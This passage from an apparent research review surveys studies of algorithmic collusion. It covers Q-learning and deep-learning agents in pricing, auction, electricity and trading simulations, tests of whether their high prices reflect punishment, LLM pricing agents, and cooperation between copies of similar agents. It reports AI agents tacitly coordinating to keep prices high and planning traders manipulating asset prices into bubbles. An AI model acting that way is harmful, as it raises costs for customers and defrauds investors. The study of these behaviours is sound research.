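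Faster algorithms address the slowness of Q-learning more directly. Q-learning is slow partly because it treats similar prices, such as 1.70 and 1.74, as unrelated. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested soft actor-critic, a method in which one neural network chooses prices and another estimates their long-run value. Each update also changes the estimates for nearby prices, and the program learns from batches of past observations. It can explore more in situations where it is less certain what to do.

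Frick's learners set continuous prices in the same logit market and took about 50,000 periods, or just under six years of hourly prices. But their profit index ranged from 0.10 to 0.60 and averaged only about 0.30, below Frick's benchmark of 0.40 for firms that choose prices uniformly at random. When Frick forced one firm to undercut the other for a period, the cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests. In most of the others, it gained the firm a few hundredths of a percent at most.

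So the faster algorithm can learn policies that are best responses to each other, but it does so less reliably than Q-learning and earns lower profits. Adding a third firm reduced the average index to about 0.25. With four firms, learning to deter undercutting took about 100,000 periods.

Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, which passed an index of 0.80 in about 5,000 periods, or seven months if prices are set hourly, but it did so by charging high prices whatever its rival did. A rival could easily exploit such a program, but until one did, customers would pay nearly the monopoly price.

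Frick also points out that the usual discount factor of 0.95 per hour makes a dollar earned a day later worth only 29 cents, a far steeper discount than any real firm would apply. Soft actor-critic avoids this problem by maximising average profit without discounting.

### Quantities and alternating moves

Firms in some industries choose how much to produce and let the market determine the price. Suppose two firms have no costs and sell at a price of 1 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are their outputs. In the Nash equilibrium, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If each produces only 1/4, the price rises from 1/3 to 1/2 and each earns 1/8.

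In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) simulated firms that used Q-learning to choose how much to produce. The firms produced less than in the Nash equilibrium, which raised the price, but usually more than a monopoly would. Even learners without memory or foresight restricted output, so such restraint need not mean that firms have learned to deter overproduction.

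Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had two Q-learners take turns setting prices. Each firm's price stayed fixed for two periods, and a firm changing its price saw only its rival's current price. The learners settled on either constant collusive prices or price cycles that were still above the competitive level. In a typical cycle of this kind, firms undercut each other step by step until one jumps back to a high price.

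Calvano and colleagues doubt that having firms take turns setting prices is a good model of software that can change its price at any moment. They add that committing to a price may itself make coordination easier, and Frick's preliminary results support this. Soft actor-critic learners earned higher profits and more often played best responses to each other when they took turns, but they did not learn any faster.

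### Auctions

In an auction, bidders collude by bidding less than they would in competition. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, found that Q-learners came to bid well below what the item was worth to them in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, but not in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid.

The difference between first-price and second-price auctions comes from how bidders recover after an experiment. In a first-price auction, a bidder does best by beating its rival by the smallest possible amount, so bids can return to a low level and then rise in small steps. In a second-price auction, the winner does not pay more for bidding higher. Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won made first-price auctions more competitive, which fits the effect of counterfactual updating.

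Public procurement reverses the roles, because firms offer to do a job and the lowest bid wins. *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2024) reduces this to a choice between a fair bid and a higher collusive bid. Suppose two equal firms compete for a contract worth 1, with a fair bid of 0.5 and a collusive bid of 0.65. In the model, firms that choose the same bid split the payment equally, so each gets 0.25 if both bid fairly and 0.325 if both collude. If only one makes the fair bid, it gets 0.5 and the other gets nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a heavy penalty for cooperating alone.

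Most algorithms rarely ended up colluding.

| Algorithm | Both of two equal firms bid high | All of five equal firms bid high |
|---|---|---|
| **Upper confidence bound bandits** | 58% | 43% |
| **Deep Q-learners** | 16% | 2% |
| **MAPPO** | 10% | 1% |
| **Thompson sampling bandits** | 4% | 1% |
| **ε-greedy bandits** | 3% | 1% |

Even the deep Q-learners' 16% is not evidence of coordination, because each bid high about 40% of the time, and two firms doing so independently would both bid high in 16% of auctions. The upper confidence bound bandits each bid high 59% of the time, so by chance both would have bid high in 35% of auctions, but they did so in 58%. They are the only learners in the table that never randomise, so identical copies keep making the same choices. With five firms of unequal strength, even these bandits all bid high in only 8% of auctions.

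Sadoune and colleagues conclude that the lowest-bid rule generally resists tacit coordination. Their result does not contradict Banchio and Skrzypacz's, because firms in Sadoune and colleagues' model have only two possible bids and cannot adjust them in small steps. It is unclear how well the rule would resist coordination if they could.

### Electricity networks

Electricity generators also compete through bids, but power lines limit who can compete with whom. If a town needs 100 megawatts and the lines into it carry only 70, a local generator has to supply the other 30. It can then bid far above its costs and still sell.

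Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, trained four simulated generators to bid on a network with seven locations. After each round, each generator received data on its own output and profit and the price at every location, but not on the other generators' bids. The study used 18 versions of the market, with different line limits, demand and differences in the generators' costs. Without line limits, prices were only modestly above those that would result if every generator bid its true cost. With limits, prices were much higher, especially when demand was high and costs were similar.

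Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then tested for collusion in three of the versions with line limits. In each, they made one generator start maximising its immediate profit. In the two versions with low demand, other generators lowered their bids, which reduced that generator's profit, and later raised them again. In the third, other generators did not respond this way, and the paper attributes the high prices to market power created by the network.

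Market power probably mattered in the first two as well. When Seredyński and Tsaousoglou retrained the generators with little memory and almost no weight on future rewards, they stopped responding to deviations, but their bids did not consistently fall.

The study did not run these tests on any version without line limits, so it shows that limits raise prices but not that they make collusion more likely. The training was also partly centralised, because the networks that evaluated the generators' actions could use information about the whole market.

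### Speculators who hold back

Slow learning is less of a problem in financial markets, because programs can trade millions of times within days. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates speculators that have private information about an asset's value and use Q-learning to learn how much to trade.

The speculators' problem resembles choosing how much to produce. Suppose that two speculators know an asset is worth 1 more than its current price, and that each unit they buy raises the price by 1. If they buy x₁ and x₂, each earns 1 − x₁ − x₂ per unit, as in the earlier example. If they compete, each buys 1/3, and the price moves two thirds of the way to the true value. If they collude, each buys 1/4, and the price moves only halfway, so other investors learn less about the asset from its price.

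Dou and colleagues found that the speculators learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would in competition. Goldstein (2026) describes two reasons. When the market has little random noise, the speculators learn price-trigger strategies like those in Green and Porter's model. When it has a lot of noise, they hold back because of a bias in learning. A run of bad luck can make a learner give up a profitable aggressive strategy, and it then rarely tries that strategy again. It corrects overestimates much sooner because it keeps using the strategies it overrates. Both mechanisms make the market less liquid, which makes it harder to trade without moving the price.

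*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the bias can persist even in efficient markets, whereas price triggers work only if prices do not already reflect too much of the available information.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a newer paper by the same economists, gives the speculators the ability to plan ahead. It also adds investors who buy when prices rise, and limits the funds of the traders who would normally correct a mispriced asset. The speculators now trade more aggressively instead of less. They buy together to start a bubble, other investors follow, and the speculators then sell together at a profit. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) describes this as manipulation. The other investors bear the cost, and prices become more volatile.

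Market makers can also coordinate. These firms offer to buy an asset at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and they earn the difference, called the spread. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites simulations by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers trained by deep reinforcement learning settled on spreads above the competitive level.

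### Do the results depend on the algorithm?

The studies use different benchmarks, so the outcomes in this table are not all on one scale.

| Study | Market | Algorithm | What agents observe | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Calvano and colleagues** | Prices, two to four firms | Q-learning | All prices from the last period | Profit index of 0.85 with two firms, 0.56 with four |
| **Waltman and Kaymak** | Quantities | Q-learning | Past actions in some versions, nothing in others | Output below the Nash level |
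| **Klein** | Alternating prices, two firms | Q-learning | The rival's current price | Constant or cycling prices above the competitive level |
| **Frick** | Prices, two to four firms | Soft actor-critic | All prices from the last period | Profit index of about 0.30 with two firms |
| **Banchio and Skrzypacz** | Advertising auctions | Q-learning | Own payoff, sometimes the lowest winning bid | Low bids in first-price auctions only |
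| **Sadoune and colleagues** | Procurement auctions | Bandits and deep learners | Past bids and payoffs for deep learners, own payoff for bandits | Mostly little collusion |
| **Seredyński and Tsaousoglou** | Electricity network | Deep actor-critic, partly centralised training | Own output and profit, all local prices | High prices, two of three tested cases consistent with collusion |
| **Dou and colleagues** | Asset trading | Q-learning | Private information and market prices | Restrained trading, higher profits |

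A coarse price list does not explain the high prices in the logit market. Calvano and colleagues still found an index of 0.70 with 100 prices instead of 15, and Frick's learners did not choose from a list.

There is no general answer to whether deep learning makes collusion more or less likely. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* cites work by Hettich (2021), in which deep Q-learners reached collusive prices faster than ordinary Q-learners in a market like Calvano's. But deep Q-learners showed no sign of coordination in Sadoune and colleagues' procurement game. Frick notes that deep reinforcement learning is unstable, and that agents fail to learn anything sensible in around two thirds of trials on standard control tasks. A firm that tested its software before use would presumably discard such failures, so averages over all runs may understate how well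 the programs it kept would perform.

The evidence is weakest on whether different algorithms would collude with each other. Identical code is clearly not enough to produce collusion, since most of the procurement learners faced copies of themselves and still competed. Calvano and colleagues' cost experiments show that firms do not need to be identical to collude. But the competitors in all of these experiments used the same learning method, and Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that coordination may be easier between programs of the same class. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* raises a related concern about trading. A market can work well despite individual traders' mistakes if those mistakes are independent, but programs built on the same model or trained on similar data may all make the same ones.

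Firms would also have to choose to use such software. Frick cites den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), who argue that a firm facing a Q-learner might do better by using a different program to exploit it while it is still learning. Once Calvano and colleagues' learners had settled, a rival had little to exploit, but settling took hundreds of thousands of periods. Faster learning would shorten the time in which a firm could exploit its rival, making learning algorithms more attractive to both.

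## Testing trained agents: punishment, partners and visibility

High prices in a simulation could come from retaliation, from correlated learning, or from agents failing to find a more profitable strategy, and the prices alone don't show which. Researchers can investigate the cause by doing things to a trained program that they cannot do to a firm, such as switching off its learning, forcing its rival to change price, giving it a new rival, or hiding the rival's prices.

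### Genuine and spurious collusion

In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call collusion genuine when a reward-punishment strategy sustains the high prices, and spurious when undercutting would be profitable but the agents have not learned this. They attribute the difference to how the agents explore.

Their test market has two firms whose identical products cost 1 to make, and customers who will pay up to 2. Some learners explore at random, less often over time, as in the original experiment. Others never pick a price at random. They start with estimates far above anything they could earn (optimistic initialisation), so they try one price after another as the estimates fall.

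Without memory, learners that explored at random almost always ended at a price of about 1.07, the lowest on the grid above cost, while those with optimistic estimates stayed well above it. With one period of memory, random explorers still competed when they gave the future little weight, but earned more than 80% of monopoly profit when patient. Optimistic learners charged high prices even with a discount factor close to zero, when no future loss could deter them. In tests with forced price cuts, punishment supported the high prices of random explorers, but not those of optimistic learners without memory or patience.

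Agents that explore at random therefore need the same memory and patience to sustain high prices as they would to sustain a threat. This is only indirect evidence of genuine collusion, because memory and patience could affect prices in other ways. The discount factor, which sets an agent's patience, also affects how strongly new rewards change its estimates. In the 2020 simulations, the profit index even rose slightly as the discount factor fell towards zero, which Calvano and colleagues attributed to the speed of updating. Memory could help agents coordinate without retaliation.

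*Learning to Charge More* (2025) identifies several kinds of policy that can keep Q-learners' prices high, so the price level alone is not enough to tell which policy the agents have learned. One is permanent retaliation, as in Friedman's equilibrium. Another, which the paper calls naive collusion, is not a Nash equilibrium unless the high price is already an equilibrium in a single period. Otherwise, some firm could profit by abandoning the policy.

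### Responses to a forced price change

The original evidence for punishment was the price war that followed when researchers forced one trained firm to undercut the other. Calvano and colleagues stress that after small cuts, both prices fell further before recovering. They argue that a system drifting back to its resting point would not be expected to move further away first, whereas punishment would produce exactly this pattern. The firm that cut its price also lowered it again in the next period, before its rival had reacted, as if it expected a price war.

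*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) reports that Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin suspected that the agents had explored too little, and criticised the use of one-period price cuts to infer punishment. Den Boer and colleagues showed that policies with no reward-punishment strategy can produce the same drop and return in prices. They used only two prices, so each firm had 16 possible policies and they could examine every pair. In their simulations, many high prices came from pairs that were not collusive equilibria. With 15 prices, each firm would have 15²²⁵ possible policies, too many to list.

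Epivent and Lambin tried the opposite intervention in the original market. They forced one firm to raise its price, and the same kind of price war followed.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso combined these tests. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners for two million periods each, then froze the policies. The average price index was 0.67. When one firm was forced to cut its price, its rival also cut in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 pairs both firms returned to their old prices or their old price cycle. When one firm was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival still cut in 960 pairs, from an average of 1.78 to about 1.51. Rivals therefore responded to a move towards the monopoly price in much the same way as they did to undercutting.

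Part of the reason is how two frozen policies combine. Each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair, and there are only 225 pairs, so prices must eventually repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 cases (89%), every starting point led to the same final prices or cycle. In those cases, prices would return after any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also repeated the forced cuts with tables of random numbers. Prices returned in 70% of trials, after 14 periods on average, compared with 99% of trials, after five periods, for trained tables. Training therefore made the return faster and more reliable, and usually led to higher final prices.

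However, a return to cooperation from every state does not rule out punishment. Pavlov is a reward-punishment strategy, and it leads two players back to cooperation from every state of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In reply to Epivent and Lambin, *Genuine or Spurious?* points out that a hostile response to price rises does not rule out punishment either, though it calls such a response a puzzling result of trial and error. But the dip in prices below the level of a small price cut is weaker evidence for punishment than it first appears, because prices move from one table entry to the next and need not return directly.

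Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also gave each agent an opponent that does punish. The opponent charged a cooperative price until the agent undercut it, then charged the Nash price forever. Of the 2,048 agents, 1,577 (77%) undercut it within four periods and never restored cooperation. The agents' tables were large enough to hold a better strategy, because the researchers wrote clean punishment rules by hand in tables of the same size.

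This test is demanding because the agents had never met such an opponent, and its cooperative price may not have been the one they had settled on. An agent could therefore deter its own partner and still fail. But the test shows that the agents had not learned to recognise threats in general. Against nine scripted opponents, only some of which punished, their average price index was only 0.155.

### New partners

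When Calvano and colleagues gave trained agents new partners and let them continue to learn, the profit index at first fell to about 0.20. A strategy that did not depend on the original partner should also have worked with a new partner that had learned the same strategy separately. They concluded that coordination is almost entirely specific to the pair.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, ran the test with learning switched off, using the same kind of market with 20 prices and several cost levels. Trained pairs had profit indices between 0.70 and 0.87. When they swapped partners between runs that differed only in their random numbers, profits fell to the Nash level on average and stayed there however long the frozen agents played. When the new partner had also trained at a different cost level, the index fell by 72% on average.

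They attribute the failure to overfitting, which means learning details of the training situation that do not recur elsewhere. Two pairs could settle on the same high price but respond differently to a price cut, so one agent's response did not fit what a partner from the other pair had learned. In the examples they examined, the mixed pairs could reach several outcomes, none of which was the price that both original pairs had charged.

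Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same on the original 15-price grid. Across 2,000 random rematches, the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, a loss of 80%. Agents from pairs that had settled on the same price did about as badly, at 0.138, so the loss came from agents having learned incompatible ways of reaching a price rather than from disagreement about which price to charge.

Agents that see less can be easier to pair with new partners. Eschenbaum and colleagues trained learners that remembered only their own last price. At higher cost levels, these learners still reached high profits, and changing partners made almost no difference. The agents whose coordination survived this change could not punish a rival, because their frozen policies did not respond to the rival's price.

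Rematching matters in practice because firms would normally train their software before using it, without access to a competitor's program. Agents that keep learning can recover, but Eschenbaum and colleagues think this would take too long in a real market. They suggest the greater danger is that firms coordinate on algorithm design. The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* goes further and argues, like *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, that competitors would probably need an explicit agreement for their programs to match so closely. It adds that the simulated programs also start at the same moment. The simulations do leave out the problem of meeting an unfamiliar program.

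### Short price cuts and longer plans

The agents deter undercutting if a firm that cuts its price ends up with lower profits. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first repeated the original calculation, in which one firm cuts its price for a single period and then returns to its learned policy. The cut was unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92%). On average, the firm gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 in the periods that followed.

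They then calculated the best response to each partner's frozen policy over any number of periods. On average, it earned 17.5% more discounted profit than the agent's learned policy. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

An invented example shows how a brief price cut can lose money while a longer one is profitable. Firms A and B both charge 1.78 and have a discount factor of 0.95. If A cuts its price to 1.62, B drops to 1.54 in the next period. A's learned policy is to join B at 1.54, after which both return to 1.78. But suppose B's table contains two entries it rarely used in training. If A stays at 1.62 instead, the first entry makes B raise its price to 1.85 and the second keeps it there.

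| Period | Prices of A and B, short cut | A's profit | Prices of A and B, longer plan | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 1.78, 1.78 | 0.322 | 1.78, 1.78 | 0.322 |
| **1** | 1.62, 1.78 | 0.354 | 1.62, 1.78 | 0.354 |
| **2** | 1.54, 1.54 | 0.252 | 1.62, 1.54 | 0.241 |
| **3 onwards** | 1.78, 1.78 | 0.322 | 1.62, 1.85 | 0.385 |
| **Change in discounted profit** | | −0.6% | | +17% |

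A is unlikely to discover the plan by chance. If its exploration rate has fallen to 1% and there are 15 prices, it randomly picks a particular price once in 1,500 periods on average, and a particular sequence of two prices once in 2.25 million. Late in training, an agent has therefore tried many single departures but almost no longer ones. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso similarly conclude that the high prices persist because the agents never try the profitable deviations.

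This also helps explain the apparent conflict with the original study, which found that firms could gain only 0.2% on average by switching to a best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret that figure as the gain from changing one price and then returning to the learned policy. This check rules out profitable longer departures only if it covers every state. In the example, A's learned policy passes the check at 1.78 but fails it in period 2, where staying at 1.62 would be better than joining B.

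Differences in training also explain part of the gap. The main population trained for a fixed time, while the original learners trained until their policies were stable. With the original stopping rule, the best reply gained 10.4% instead of 17.5%. The 10.4% figure comes from only five pairs, so it is uncertain how much the original learners could have gained by switching to a best reply.

If a lack of experience limits the agents' coordination, a finer price grid should weaken it, because the same training has to cover many more table entries. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. But with 100 prices, a table has a million entries, so two million periods allow an average of only two updates per entry. Two firms would also produce an index of about 0.24 if each charged roughly 1.58, the best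 price against a rival that prices at random. The agents trained on fine grids may therefore have learned little about each other.

Calvano and colleagues gave their learners 100 prices to choose from and trained them until their policies were stable. The learners reached a profit index of 0.70, which corresponds to a price index of about 0.49 if both firms charge the same price. Finer price grids thus weakened coordination in both studies, but much less when training lasted longer.

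### Is it punishment?

The case for calling the behaviour punishment is that a firm that briefly undercuts its partner usually ends up worse off. Harsher responses also correlated with higher profits across different learning settings (0.76). Agents that experiment at random benefit from a rule that restarts cooperation after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues never saw permanent retaliation, which they explain would soon trap the agents using it in a price war.

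The case against is that a reward-punishment strategy has to make every departure unprofitable, and these policies do not. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that retaliation may help to stabilise prices against simple price cuts, but they describe the deterrence as incomplete, which seems the most accurate description. By the definitions in *Genuine or Spurious?*, the collusion is genuine when tested against a one-period cut but spurious when tested against the best available plan.

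A competitor that tried a few short price cuts would find them unprofitable and miss the gap, but one that could copy the program and search its policy would find a better plan. That plan works only while the policy stays frozen. In the example, B earns 0.209 at a price of 1.85, less than under ordinary competition, so it would probably change its policy if it were still learning.

The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* also objects that Q-learners take so long to find collusive equilibria that the resulting profits are irrelevant to the firm's objective. With a discount factor of 0.95, profit 90 periods away is worth 1% as much as profit today, while learning takes hundreds of thousands of periods. A firm with that objective would have no reason to wait for training to finish. This objection concerns whether firms would adopt such programs and doesn't address how the programs behave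 once trained.

### Keeping the same partner

All these studies trained the same two agents together throughout. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, varied whether agents kept the same partner. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in September 2026, before the first run that counted, so that they could not choose the tests to suit the results.

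Four agents sold in 16 simultaneous two-firm markets for 8,000 rounds, under the logit model with 33 prices. In half of the runs each agent kept the same partner, and in the other half the software reshuffled the pairs about every 50 rounds. Arslan and colleagues also varied whether agents could see their rivals' prices and whether they could send short messages. The researchers ran each of the eight combinations with five sets of random numbers, for 40 runs in total. The messages did not matter, because in a check the agents wrote the same sentence whatever was happening in the market.

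Each agent consisted of a small language model and a Q-learning table, and the table effectively set the price. The table had only 21 states because it grouped past prices into four ranges.

Keeping the same partner raised the average profit index over training by 0.27, and the difference was positive in all 20 comparisons. The table separates the registered tests from analyses the researchers added later.

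| Same partner compared with changing partners | Difference | 95% interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Profit index, averaged over training** | +0.27 | 0.20 to 0.35 | Registered, primary test |
| **Retaliation beyond an ordinary competitive response** | +1.48 | −1.50 to 4.75 | Registered, inconclusive |
| **Profit index, rivals' prices hidden** | +0.30 | 0.24 to 0.35 | Chosen after seeing the data |
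| **Profit index at the end, prices hidden** | +0.52 | 0.42 to 0.62 | Chosen after seeing the data |
| **Profit index at the end, prices visible** | +0.15 | −0.13 to 0.46 | Chosen after seeing the data |
| **Profit index, plain Q-learners in 25 further sets of runs** | +0.31 | 0.27 to 0.34 | Exploratory |

The results with hidden prices are the most informative about punishment, because a trained policy that cannot see its rival's price cannot retaliate against a cut. Yet these agents averaged a profit index of 0.53 with a permanent partner and 0.23 with changing ones. Random prices would have given 0.38, so part of the difference came from changing partners pushing profits down. Most of the prices were also not equilibria. In 80% of tests with permanent partners, an agent could have raised its profit immediately with a modest price cut, and its rival would not have responded.

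When prices were visible, having a permanent partner mostly helped agents learn to charge high prices sooner. The contrast with hidden prices was clearer in exploratory runs of a million rounds. With visible prices, the table-based learners reached a profit index of 0.86 with a permanent partner and 0.79 with changing ones. With hidden prices, they reached 0.65 and 0.06, respectively. Given enough time, learners that could see prices learned to keep them high even with several familiar partners, while those that could not see them needed a permanent one.

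This seems to conflict with the finding in *Genuine or Spurious?* that agents without memory compete when they explore randomly. A likely reason is that Arslan and colleagues' agents had some memory. Even when they could not see the rival, their table had four states, apparently one for each range of the agent's own last price. Eschenbaum and colleagues' learners also remembered their own last price, and they kept prices high although they could not retaliate. If this is the reason, memory can help agents keep prices high even when it does not let them threaten retaliation.

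### Retaliation or ordinary competition?

A firm may follow its rival's price cut simply because a lower price has become more profitable. Near the monopoly price in this market, a firm's most profitable price falls by a little over a third of any cut its rival makes. A test that counts every such reduction as retaliation will misclassify ordinary competition as punishment.

Arslan and colleagues forced one firm to cut its price, measured the rival's total response over 25 rounds, and subtracted how a firm that ignored the future would have responded. Among rivals able to detect the cut, this short-sighted response accounted for between a third and a half of the apparent punishment in most conditions, and exceeded it in one.

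The remaining retaliation was slightly greater with permanent partners, but the registered test was inconclusive. The researchers had planned the test with only about an even chance of detecting the smallest effect they considered important. Also, in 43% of the tests with visible prices, the forced cut stayed within the same price range, so the rival's table could not reflect it. The result therefore leaves open whether the agents learned to punish. In the 25 further sets of runs, plain Q-learners with a visible rival showed some sign of learned punishment, but on only one of the two measures that the researchers required to agree.

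Another registered test swapped agents' partners after training. Among agents trained with permanent partners, the profit index fell by an average of 0.18. The drop was 0.33 for those that could see prices and 0.02 for those that could not, which matches Eschenbaum and colleagues' finding that policies blind to the rival survive rematching. The drop does not show that permanent partners had adapted especially closely to each other. In a later test that paired agents with complete strangers, plain Q-learners lost 0.28 if they had trained with permanent partners and 0.18 if they had trained with changing ones, but this difference is too uncertain to interpret. A further registered test hid rivals' prices from the trained agents and found no clear change in retaliation.

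### Coupling as an explanation

Spontaneous coupling could explain why prices rise without retaliation, since changing partners should break the correlation between learners' estimates. Arslan and colleagues settled on this explanation after seeing most of the results, but wrote down predictions before running the further experiments, all of which were exploratory.

Some results fit the coupling explanation well. With only two agents, reshuffling cannot change who meets whom, and the effect disappeared (difference −0.03, interval −0.07 to 0.02). It also disappeared when the learners used counterfactual updating, which in theory prevents coupling. But counterfactual updating should also have brought profits close to the Nash level, and the index stayed around 0.3.

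The agents' tables also gave mixed evidence. As predicted, permanent partners developed more similar tables than agents that did not meet. But among plain Q-learners with hidden prices, about half of this similarity also appeared between agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. Of 15 predictions, seven were right about the direction of the effect, one was partly right, four were wrong, and three could not be counted as right or wrong.

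Because of a programming mistake, each agent in one variant kept about three permanent partners in different markets. This raised the profit index by only 0.05 over full reshuffling, compared with 0.23 for a single permanent partner. The number of partners may therefore matter more than how long each pairing lasts, although the interval for three partners was wide. Coupling could explain this result. A simpler possible explanation is that an agent with several partners learns the best price against their average behaviour, which is more competitive than the behaviour of one familiar partner.

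### Other kinds of agent

The effect depends on how the agents learn. Arslan and colleagues removed the Q-learning table and trained the language model alone with a policy gradient, a method that directly raises the probability of actions that earned more. In three exploratory sets of runs, the profit index was 0.18 with permanent partners and 0.11 with changing ones. Prices stayed near the competitive level, and changing partners made no clear difference. In a simpler model without language, policy gradients never reached a collusive outcome in 265 tests, while Q-learning reached some in the same environment.

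A policy-gradient learner that does not find a collusive outcome by itself can still keep one. When the researchers started such a learner in a collusive equilibrium, it stayed there in all 80 tests if its choices were nearly deterministic, but not if they were more random. The null result also does not extend to every policy-gradient method, since proximal policy optimisation led to high prices in Frick's simulations.

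Arslan and colleagues then tried language models with no training in the market. Each model received a prompt showing its last 30 rounds and set prices for 500 rounds, either with one partner or with a new one every round. These runs were also exploratory, with predictions written down beforehand. The table gives the profit index over the last 100 rounds.

| Model | Rival's price in the prompt | Same partner | New partner every round | Difference (95% interval) |
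|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | Left out | 0.46 | 0.08 | +0.38 (0.24 to 0.52) |
| **Qwen2.5 7B, repeated** | Left out | 0.48 | 0.04 | +0.44 (0.37 to 0.53) |
| **Qwen2.5 14B** | Left out | 0.73 | 0.19 | +0.55 (0.31 to 0.79) |
| **Mistral 7B** | Left out | 0.97 | 0.98 | −0.01 (−0.03 to 0.01) |
| **OLMo 2 7B** | Left out | 0.84 | 0.84 | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | Shown | 0.48 | 0.26 | +0.22 (0.02 to 0.42) |
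| **Qwen2.5 7B, repeated** | Shown | 0.38 | 0.38 | +0.01 (−0.14 to 0.16) |
| **Qwen2.5 14B** | Shown | 0.83 | 0.74 | +0.09 (0.00 to 0.19) |

Only the Qwen models responded to keeping the same partner, and they did so reliably only when the prompt left out the rival's price. Retaliation was still possible without that information, because a model could have worked out the rival's price from its own sales. For the 7B model, most of the difference came from low prices among agents with changing partners. The index for permanent partners was only slightly above the 0.38 that random prices would produce.

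Changing partners also gives a model a confusing record, because the same price earns different amounts against different rivals. To separate this from the effect of the partner itself, the researchers showed each 7B model only its earlier rounds with its current partner. The index for changing partners then rose from 0.04 to 0.25 and the gap shrank to 0.23, so the mixed or more recent history accounted for about half of the original difference.

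The Mistral and OLMo models charged high prices with either kind of partner, and the researchers did not test whether those models responded to their rivals. They did test the 14B Qwen model, with the rival's price in the prompt. The model priced close to the Nash level against an opponent that always charged the Nash price, so its high prices in the main experiment depended on what its rivals did.

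## Copies of one agent: symmetry and focal points

Two copies of a deterministic program make the same choice whenever they receive the same input, even if they have never trained together. So in the investment game, they either both invest and earn 3.6 dollars each, or both keep their money and earn 2 dollars each.

Douglas Hofstadter argued that a copy that knows this and cares only about its own income should invest. Players who reason identically about the same problem should expect to reach the same answer, so they should choose the answer that is best if everyone chooses it. This is known as superrationality. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (Sasidevan and Sinha, 2015) says that Anatol Rapoport had already made much the same argument about the Prisoner's Dilemma.

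The usual objection is that one copy's choice does not cause the other's, so keeping the money earns 0.2 dollars more whatever the other copy does. This reasoning follows causal decision theory, in which an agent judges a choice only by its effects. In evidential decision theory, the agent also considers what the choice indicates, so a copy can treat its own decision to invest as evidence that the other copy will invest too. Philosophers have argued about this since 1969 using Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already put money in a box, or left it empty, depending on what it expected the player to do.

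The economist Ken Binmore raised a related objection, that superrational players consider only the outcomes in which both act alike, which in effect turns two separate decisions into one collective decision. Sasidevan and Sinha reply that symmetric players should choose the same strategy but not always the same action. If each player cooperates with probability p, they can find the p that earns the most when both use it. In the investment game each earns 2 + 2(g − 1)p on average, so both should always invest. But suppose that each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 10 and a lone cooperator earns nothing. Each player then does best by cooperating two thirds of the time, which earns 3.67 on average. This version allows the players to act differently, but it still assumes that a player who changes its own p also changes the other's, which a causal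 decision theorist denies.

### Making similarity part of the game

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) avoids the dispute by analysing the choice the agents' owners make. Each owner submits a policy, which then observes a number measuring how different the two policies are. An owner who changes its policy also changes what the other policy observes, and so influences what the other policy does.

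For example, suppose each owner in the investment game picks a threshold, and its agent invests if the difference it observes is at most that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always invest. If one owner lowers its threshold to 0.9, its own agent invests only 80% of the time, which gains the owner 0.04 dollars on average. But the other agent also observes a larger difference and invests only 90% of the time, which costs the owner 0.18 dollars. So neither owner wants to lower its threshold. With this kind of noise, joint investment is an equilibrium if g is at least 4/3.

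Oesterheld and colleagues proved a folk theorem for such games. With a suitable measure of difference, the owners can sustain any outcome that gives each at least its minimax payoff. They also proved that more natural measures, under which copies look most alike, allow fewer outcomes. In symmetric games like the investment game, the best equilibrium under these measures gives both owners the same payoff.

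Learners rarely find these equilibria without help. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a complex version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and none of the 26 pairs that started from scratch learned to cooperate. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs went on to cooperate partially. The average payoff was −2.77, compared with −5 for joint defection and −1 for joint cooperation.

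### How much similarity is enough

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) defines an equilibrium for agents that are similar but not identical. Each player believes that if it changes its strategy, the other player will make the same change with probability b. A shared strategy is a similarity-based equilibrium if, given this belief, neither player expects to gain by changing it. With b = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and with b = 1 the players are exact copies.

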